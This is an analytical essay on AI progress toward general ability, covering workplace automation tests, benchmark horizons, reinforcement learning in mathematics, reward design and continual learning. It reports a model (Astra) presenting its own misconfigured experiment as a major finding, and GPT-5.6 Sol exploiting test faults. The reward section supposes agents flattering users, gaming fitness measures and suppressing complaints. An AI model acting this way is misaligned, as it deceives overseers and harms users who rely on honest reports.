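The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to use tools and gather context for themselves, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would need 100% to be comfortable handing over a task.

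The remaining 35% could be the hardest part, because an employee could meet most of the criteria for an experiment and still waste it. In one pilot experiment, Astra, which had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, gave the models too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities.

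Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

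A single index can hide differences like these. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the same index but trailed it by three on software engineering.

The "none on any task" result is narrower than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. The company now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the models will always appear unable to do anything, so the list of removed tasks is as informative as the scores. The result also comes from a single employer whose staff do unusually analytical work.

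### Evidence from AI at work

AI companies have published some figures on how well agents do real work for their own researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents in OpenAI's internal data completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

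Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from real work contradict the long horizons estimated from benchmarks. Using benchmark scores, Naam estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. The horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the real-work horizons were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google.

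Some of the gap may come from the method. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. Impossible tasks can also sharply lower an 80% horizon, an objection Naam considers. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. Still, it would take a lot of impossible tasks to reduce the horizon from a day to a few minutes, and METR's own results on messy work also suggest that the method doesn't explain the whole gap.

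AI that often fails alone can still help people a great deal. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people who used Fable 5 with people who used Opus 4.6. Both groups had eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That would be a large productivity gain for an employer, but people were still directing the work, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires "highly autonomous" systems.

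Effects on employment are harder to detect. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or working hours in Danish records. Both studies predate the models discussed here. A newer study would still measure how employers use AI, which is only indirect evidence of what it can do.

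Even if a model could do an accountant's entire job, a firm might still need a year to connect it to clients' records, agree on who pays for its mistakes, and persuade a regulator to accept its signature. During that year, employment figures would look the same as if the model could not do the job.

Slow adoption can also reflect a lack of ability. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores because work that is 65% acceptable still needs a person to find and fix the rest. If they are right, models could improve for years with little effect on employment, then quickly take over many tasks as their work became good enough for each.

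Looking at where adoption faces the fewest obstacles can help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, know how to use them, and don't need an outside regulator's permission to let an agent write code. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. If agents still fail at most complex inference coding at OpenAI, caution or slow paperwork can hardly be the main reason.

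### How much work the tests cover

All of these tests measure work done at a computer. METR's original tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects that a client can describe in a brief and judge from the finished files. GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, but its nursing tasks test documents rather than patient care.

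Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do entirely from home account for less than half of American wages. The other jobs involve at least some work that these tests could not cover. The tests also omit much remote work, such as managing a team for a year or teaching a child who has stopped trying.

Testing physical work would take robots, and a fair comparison would have to include their cost and how often they break down. A care robot, for example, would need to lift a frail patient who suddenly loses their balance in a bathroom the robot has never seen. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons don't measure whether any machine can do that.

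## Whether learning from experience can go beyond human knowledge

Current models do best at work that a program can check, partly because reinforcement learning lets them practise it without a person marking each attempt. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued that such practice could take AI well past people in many fields. By experience they mean data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the result, rather than records of what people have written or done.

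Their argument has four premises:

1. Imitating human data cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields.
2. An agent that learns from its own actions generates better data as it improves.
3. Consequences throughout the real world can supply the rewards.
4. Agents can keep learning in such settings over a lifetime.

They conclude that agents that learn mainly from experience will become broadly superhuman.

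Silver and Sutton promise "truly superhuman agents" but don't define AGI. They close by predicting that agents will surpass every human "in many domains". An agent that beat everyone at mathematics and chip design but couldn't run a shop could fulfil that prediction, yet it would fail any definition of AGI that requires at least ordinary human ability in every domain.

If imitation could also produce superhuman ability, learning from experience might still work, but it would no longer be the only route. The argument would fail if an agent's data stopped improving. Games and mathematics are good places to test both points because they avoid the harder questions about real-world rewards and lifelong learning.

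### Learning to prove a theorem

Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. In this language, a computer checks every step of a proof, even for a theorem as simple as "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true." *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) explains how AlphaProof learns.

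- The state is what AlphaProof sees, namely the facts it may use and the goals it still has to prove. At the start there are no facts and one goal, the theorem itself.
- An action is a command in Lean, called a tactic. AlphaProof might begin by assuming that P and Q are both true. Lean then lists this assumption as a fact and leaves "Q and P" as the goal.
- The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

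One more tactic, which simplifies the goal using the assumption, completes the proof for a total of −2. AlphaProof could instead split the goal into Q and P and prove each with one more tactic. This proof scores −3 because AlphaProof counts only the longest branch.

AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates the total reward from each state, and a search program uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore. When Lean accepts a proof, training makes the successful tactics more likely and corrects the estimates. AlphaProof then needs less searching to prove similar theorems, which leaves more computing for harder ones.

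Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. It also relied on much other human work. According to Hubert and colleagues, the network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of single proof steps. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practice on. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever statement resulted.

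Its success on unseen problems rose throughout reinforcement learning. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, which is good evidence that training added an ability that extra search could not replace.

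AlphaProof also shows how an agent's data can stop improving. By the end of training, it had settled all but a fraction of its 80 million problems, so it could learn little more from most of them. For the hardest new problems, it therefore generated easier or more general variants and trained on those. Its score on the past Olympiad problems rose from 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search to 58.3% with up to 500 chip-days of this training per problem.

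At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. It failed the other two, both in combinatorics. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then took two to three days on each one it solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score. The people who set the contest already knew the answers, so this result shows AI going beyond the proofs it imitated, but not beyond human knowledge.

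AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, went beyond human knowledge. Its predecessor AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. Each improvement gave it a stronger opponent and therefore better training data. It became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play.

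That success is hard to copy elsewhere. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and self-play produces endless new positions. Mathematics has no such starting position, which is why AlphaProof needed problems from people. Language models depend on human data even more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model with random settings would hardly ever produce an answer that earned a reward. In practice, developers always start from a model that has learned from people.

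### How far imitation can go

Silver and Sutton argue that human data is not enough because it cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They also say that developers have used most of the good data, or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures for either claim.

Developers have trained language models with a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as on human text, so the models' continued improvement since 2025 doesn't show what imitation alone could have done.

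*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes almost the opposite view to Silver and Sutton's. It reports that further training on just 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. On this view, the best explanation is that pretraining had already supplied the ability, and no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply. That explanation is plausible for the problems tested, but the limit on later training is much too strong as a general claim about learning, because AlphaZero had no pretraining.

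Shen and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by training small language models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models trained on more human games improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it. However, as total computation increased, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose too, from 5% to 32% for one size of model. Human data remained useful in this experiment, but with diminishing returns.

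Imitation can also produce a system better than any of the people it learned from. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent. A system that learned to give the majority answer would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The method fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago and might therefore attribute physical events to spirits. Experiments could correct that mistake, but taking the majority answer could not, because the experts shared it.

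The claim that human data cannot capture new discoveries is weaker in mathematics than in medicine. A theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down, so proving it requires no new observations. A system that had learned only from human texts might find the proof by combining known ideas. It could not work out a new drug's side effects this way if the existing data did not determine them.

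### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives language models new abilities or only makes them better at using the ones they have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

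A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

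Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions that had also had reinforcement learning. The versions with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding and image tests gave similar results, though they mostly started from models with some training beyond pretraining. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

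Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When an attempt counted only if the reasoning was also correct, reinforcement learning helped however many attempts the model was given. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by reading the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution. They also point out that a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

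Several later studies support them, at least for ordinary training methods. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that models sometimes could solve more problems partway through training but then lost the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model solved only after reinforcement learning and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model solved all 29. Longer training improved the model's reasoning, but only modestly.

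Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of an answer account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from an American mathematics contest, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on the first attempt from 10% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

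Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a lot even if it changed only a few of the model's choices, because choosing correctly at the few points where it matters can be most of a skill. A grandmaster and a good club player might agree on most moves in a game of chess, and the grandmaster would win because of the moves where they differ.

The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, the starting model failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, but it solved all of them after reinforcement learning.

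Ordinary training had failed on these puzzles. The method compares a model's successful attempts with its unsuccessful ones, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Once the model had its first few complete successes, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

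Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, to test whether skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer. The skills carried over to harder simulations and to some new combinations, but much less well to problems that needed a different kind of solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test by some of the same researchers, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy.

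In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues found both effects in the same models. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

These results support Silver and Sutton's second premise, that an agent's data improves as the agent does, but only if some of its attempts succeed or it gets credit for partial progress. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also notes that the problems that most need new reasoning give a model no reward to learn from. In Manufactoria, people solved this by designing the partial credit. Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change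 their result.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one also matters less for long problems. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model has a 10% chance of getting each step right. It would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find the whole proof. If reinforcement learning raised the chance to 90% per step, the model would succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Training would make the whole proof achievable in practice, even though the base model could already produce each step.

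### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no person had proved. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from "an internal frontier model". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and that the release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find just by trying enough cases.

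On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

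So AI can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. It is much less clear how much learning from experience contributed to this. Yue and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the main driver behind earlier reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and the models of 2026 were probably trained with much more of it. But such models are also pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics.

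To separate the two contributions, someone would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and computing power. Researchers have done this with small open models, but no such comparison seems to be public for the systems behind these proofs. Outsiders also know little about how the OpenAI model worked on each problem, since Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of its attempts for only ten of the proofs.

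Each OpenAI result took an estimated three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, whereas AlphaProof practised for days on variants of a single Olympiad problem. The OpenAI model therefore probably had most of the necessary skill before it saw the problem. This suggests that the skill came from its training, but not which part of the training produced it.

The Riemann proof also owes much to human ideas. In Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A system that learned only by imitation might be able to combine known ideas like this. But reinforcement learning might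 equally have allowed Claude to carry the combination through such a long argument.

There is better evidence that experience helped in the search for an earlier result. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other instances of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the function.

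These checks count as experience under Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning, which includes an agent adapting to feedback within its context, without any change to the underlying model. They show that trial and error can help an AI discover something nobody knew, but not that Claude acquired its mathematical ability that way.

In a comment that Mowshowitz also quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Mathematics is unusually easy to test. A failed proof uses only computing time, and Lean checks proofs without relying on anyone's opinion, so AlphaProof could learn from millions of attempts. Medicine allows far fewer attempts, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an AI-designed drug would still need trials that nobody could complete overnight.

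## Whether experience can produce general ability in the open world

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the language whose checker determined whether AlphaProof's proofs were correct. Silver and Sutton think agents can instead get rewards from measured consequences, such as exam results or sales, and keep learning from them for years. Experiments in games and mathematics can't test these two premises, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that agents can learn from experience in those fields.

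### Is reward enough?

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that intelligence could arise from maximising a single reward. One of their examples was a squirrel whose only goal is to get food. It has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and cope with rival squirrels. On this view, nobody needs to design these abilities separately, because pursuing a simple goal in a complicated world already requires them.

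The hypothesis doesn't specify how much experience an agent would need. Evolution, if it counts as trial and error, took hundreds of millions of years to produce a squirrel.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argued that animals and people balance several goals, such as food and safety, and that an agent should track its goals separately. An agent with one combined reward must fix the trade-off between goals in advance, and may have to relearn its behaviour if that trade-off changes.

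David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in 2021 that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action can't express some goals. Suppose a robot must keep to the same side in two corridors, either left or right. Always going left and always going right must both earn the maximum reward. Both sides are then best choices in each corridor, so going left in one and right in the other also earns the maximum, even though it breaks the rule. Letting the robot remember which side it chose solves the problem, so the result limits how designers can write rewards but doesn't refute the hypothesis.

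### A reward for getting fit

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement because people rate an answer before seeing its effects, as when an expert rates health advice that no one has followed yet. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters wrongly dismiss. A grounded reward depends on the effects of the agent's actions. A person can still provide it. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

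Few goals correspond to a single measurement, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to suit each user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. It could, for instance, give one point per 1,000 daily steps, two points per hour of sleep, and one point for each beat per minute that the resting heart rate is below 80.

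| | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 | 6.5 hours | 70 | 29 |
| After three months of real training | 9,000 | 7 hours | 66 | 37 |
| After three months of gaming the measures | 15,000 | 9 hours | 58 | 55 |

In the last row, the user clips the step counter to a dog, lies still in bed until the tracker records sleep, and takes beta blockers, which lower heart rate without improving fitness. The agent would learn to recommend all three if it found that they raised the reward.

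An agent can also go wrong when its readings are accurate. It might persuade a keen swimmer to take gentle walks instead, because swimming adds no steps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Silver and Sutton propose to fix this by letting users correct the reward, so that a little human feedback would guide a great deal of automatic learning. The agent tries to improve the measurements from day to day. Over a longer period, users report how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements. If the swimmer complained of feeling less fit, for example, the network could give steps less weight.

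The alignment objection is that user satisfaction is another measure the agent can game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's overall objective, so the agent could do well by flattering users or setting them easy targets. Users also can't complain about harm they haven't noticed, so a plan that caused heart disease after twenty years might get excellent ratings until then. A more capable agent might learn that complaints change its reward and find ways to prevent them. Models already exploit faults in their tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it.

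Silver and Sutton reply that a reward people can correct is safer than a fixed one. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, the agent's reward would change when people showed concern, long before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. The reply works for the swimmer, who would notice the problem within weeks and could recover. It is much weaker if the harm is hidden or permanent, or if the agent controls what people see.

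### Work that is hard to check

Good reward signals are also scarce for open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks that are easy to check.

Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

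The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the model budget unspent.

A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this. Other AI systems reviewed the agent's drafts dozens of times and identified many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings. More feedback would not necessarily help an agent that can't make good use of criticism within a project.

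Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that ease of checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer. He also thinks skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to others. He grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

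Both sides could be right. If scores rose from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 10 to 35 on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 30 points to 55, even though the open-ended score had more than tripled. If AGI is defined as requiring both kinds of work, it would arrive only when the lower score reached the threshold.

### Why deployed models stop learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most companies stop changing the weights before release, so the mistakes a model makes after that don't alter them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed say the main reason is the lack of a good algorithm for learning after that point. There are also practical reasons, such as testing. A company tests a model before releasing it, and would have to keep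 testing one that changed with every conversation.

Some products do learn from use. Javed gives the example of Tab, which suggests code as programmers type. Its developer, Cursor, collects data from many users and updates the model in batches. This helps the model learn lessons that apply to everyone, but it doesn't let one user teach it something specific.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989. A model with two weights can show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts restaurant bills by adding one weight for a main course and another for a dessert. It has learned that a main course costs £5 but has never seen a dessert, so its weights are 5 and 0.

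The model is then trained on a bill of £9 for both, £4 more than it predicted. An ordinary update divides the correction equally, making the weights 7 and 2. The model now gets the new bill right but predicts £7 for a main course. If the first weight had been nearly fixed, almost all of the correction would have gone to the second, making the weights about 5 and 4, and the model would get both bills right.

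Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and having the network learn these step sizes too. The weight to protect is easy to identify in the restaurant example, but this is much harder in a network with billions of weights that each contribute to many abilities.

The other part of the solution is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. Sutton and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024, but that paper was mainly about a different problem, in which networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones. A company also couldn't simply apply the new methods to an existing model. Javed says developers would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything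 else.

### Longer contexts and external memory

An agent can also learn without changing its weights. It can keep its whole history in its context window, or use software that saves notes and retrieves them later. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared these methods on series of related tasks from six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

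gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system's gain was 25.4%. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Model | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
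| Automatic retrieval of saved facts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Playbook updated after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the leading systems, but the most elaborate memory system was also the most expensive and one of the least effective. In one series, agents answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, many of which changed halfway through. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after learning that their answers were wrong.

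*Continual Learning Exam* uses 120 longer professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent lists the bugs that affect a company's computer chip, then needs that list to repair the design and later to warn customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level.

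The scores are low partly because levels an agent never reaches count as failures. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level it attempted would pass about 46% of all levels and complete 24% of the tasks, which is close to the actual result. The total therefore doesn't show how much the best system learned. It might have learned a lot and needed all of it for the harder levels, or it might have learned little and already been good at the work. Asawa and colleagues' comparison with an inexperienced copy is better evidence about learning, though their models date from spring 2026.

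In *Continual Learning Exam*, Asawa and colleagues tested only systems with fixed weights. Their results show that current models make limited use of stored experience, but they don't show that updating the weights would work better.

### Does learning within a context count?

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton count adaptation within a context as learning. In the 2026 interview, Sutton gives it much less credit, objecting that the models' "weights never change". Javed explains that new text changes a model's state, but training has already fixed how the model will respond to that state. He wants agents to be able to change both.

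An agent that reads the rules of an unfamiliar game, improves with practice and keeps its notes for the following week has learned something by any ordinary standard. But keeping notes is different from remembering, and few people would say that a notebook restores the memory of someone with severe amnesia. The difference matters most when there is a great deal to learn. If an agent took in 50,000 tokens an hour, it would fill a context window of a million tokens in 20 hours, while a human employee works nearly 2,000 hours a year. Over a year, the agent would have to leave out or condense most of its experience, and might lose details it later needed.

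Some learning also seems to change how a person perceives and acts, beyond adding facts. Javed describes people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which instructions alone would not have taught them to do. It is an open question whether a language model with fixed weights could change in a comparable way. A definition of AGI based on learning should therefore test for lasting skill after a long period of work, regardless of where the agent stores that skill.

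### Slow and dangerous trials

Even an agent with a good reward and a perfect memory needs results to learn from, and these can be slow to arrive. A fitness agent might wait three months to find out whether one plan had worked. Many copies could get more results by advising different people at once and sharing what they learned, but they would still have to wait ten years to see a plan's ten-year effects. Silver and Sutton think these delays could slow AI's ability to improve itself.

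Learning by trial and error also requires making mistakes. A program can lose a million games of chess without harming anyone, but a medical agent can't learn which doses are fatal by trying random ones on patients.

Simulation lets an agent make mistakes safely. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to compare plans before trying one. For example, the model might predict how joining a gym would affect a user's sleep. The agent would correct the model whenever a prediction was wrong.

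A simulation works best when people already understand what they are simulating. It can give a self-driving car thousands of encounters with a child running into the road, which are rare in reality and would be unacceptable to stage. Javed accepts that such training is useful but points out that it takes a lot of human work, because engineers have to keep finding and correcting differences between the simulator and real roads. Sutton adds that no small program can capture the wear in a robot's motors or what other people are thinking. A simulator can't reveal a drug's unknown side effect if it leaves out the biology that causes it.

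Tests on past data can mislead in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up slow drug trials. Faster trials would help an agent learn medicine sooner, but someone would still have to check simulated results against real patients.

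### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue these ideas. Sutton left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 and founded Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the trillion-weight model they have in mind can't do this on current hardware, because its memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years.

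By 2019, MuZero, a DeepMind system that Silver worked on, could learn a model of an Atari game and then plan with it. Sutton's claim that the field still lacks systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it is therefore too strong. Javed makes the more careful claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as thinking of a flight to another city as one action rather than thousands of small movements.

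Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he thinks will discourage the large companies from trying them. This may be true, but then poor early results would not settle whether the approach was wrong. Nichols (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify* that Sequoia Capital has invested in Oak Lab, so Sequoia's interview is a statement of plans by people with money at stake.

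Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much larger. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*). It aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of its senior researchers worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the computing for what *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls "superlearners". Neither company seems to have published a system that learns continually in the open world, so the case for both still rests on their founders' earlier work.

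### Which definitions success would satisfy

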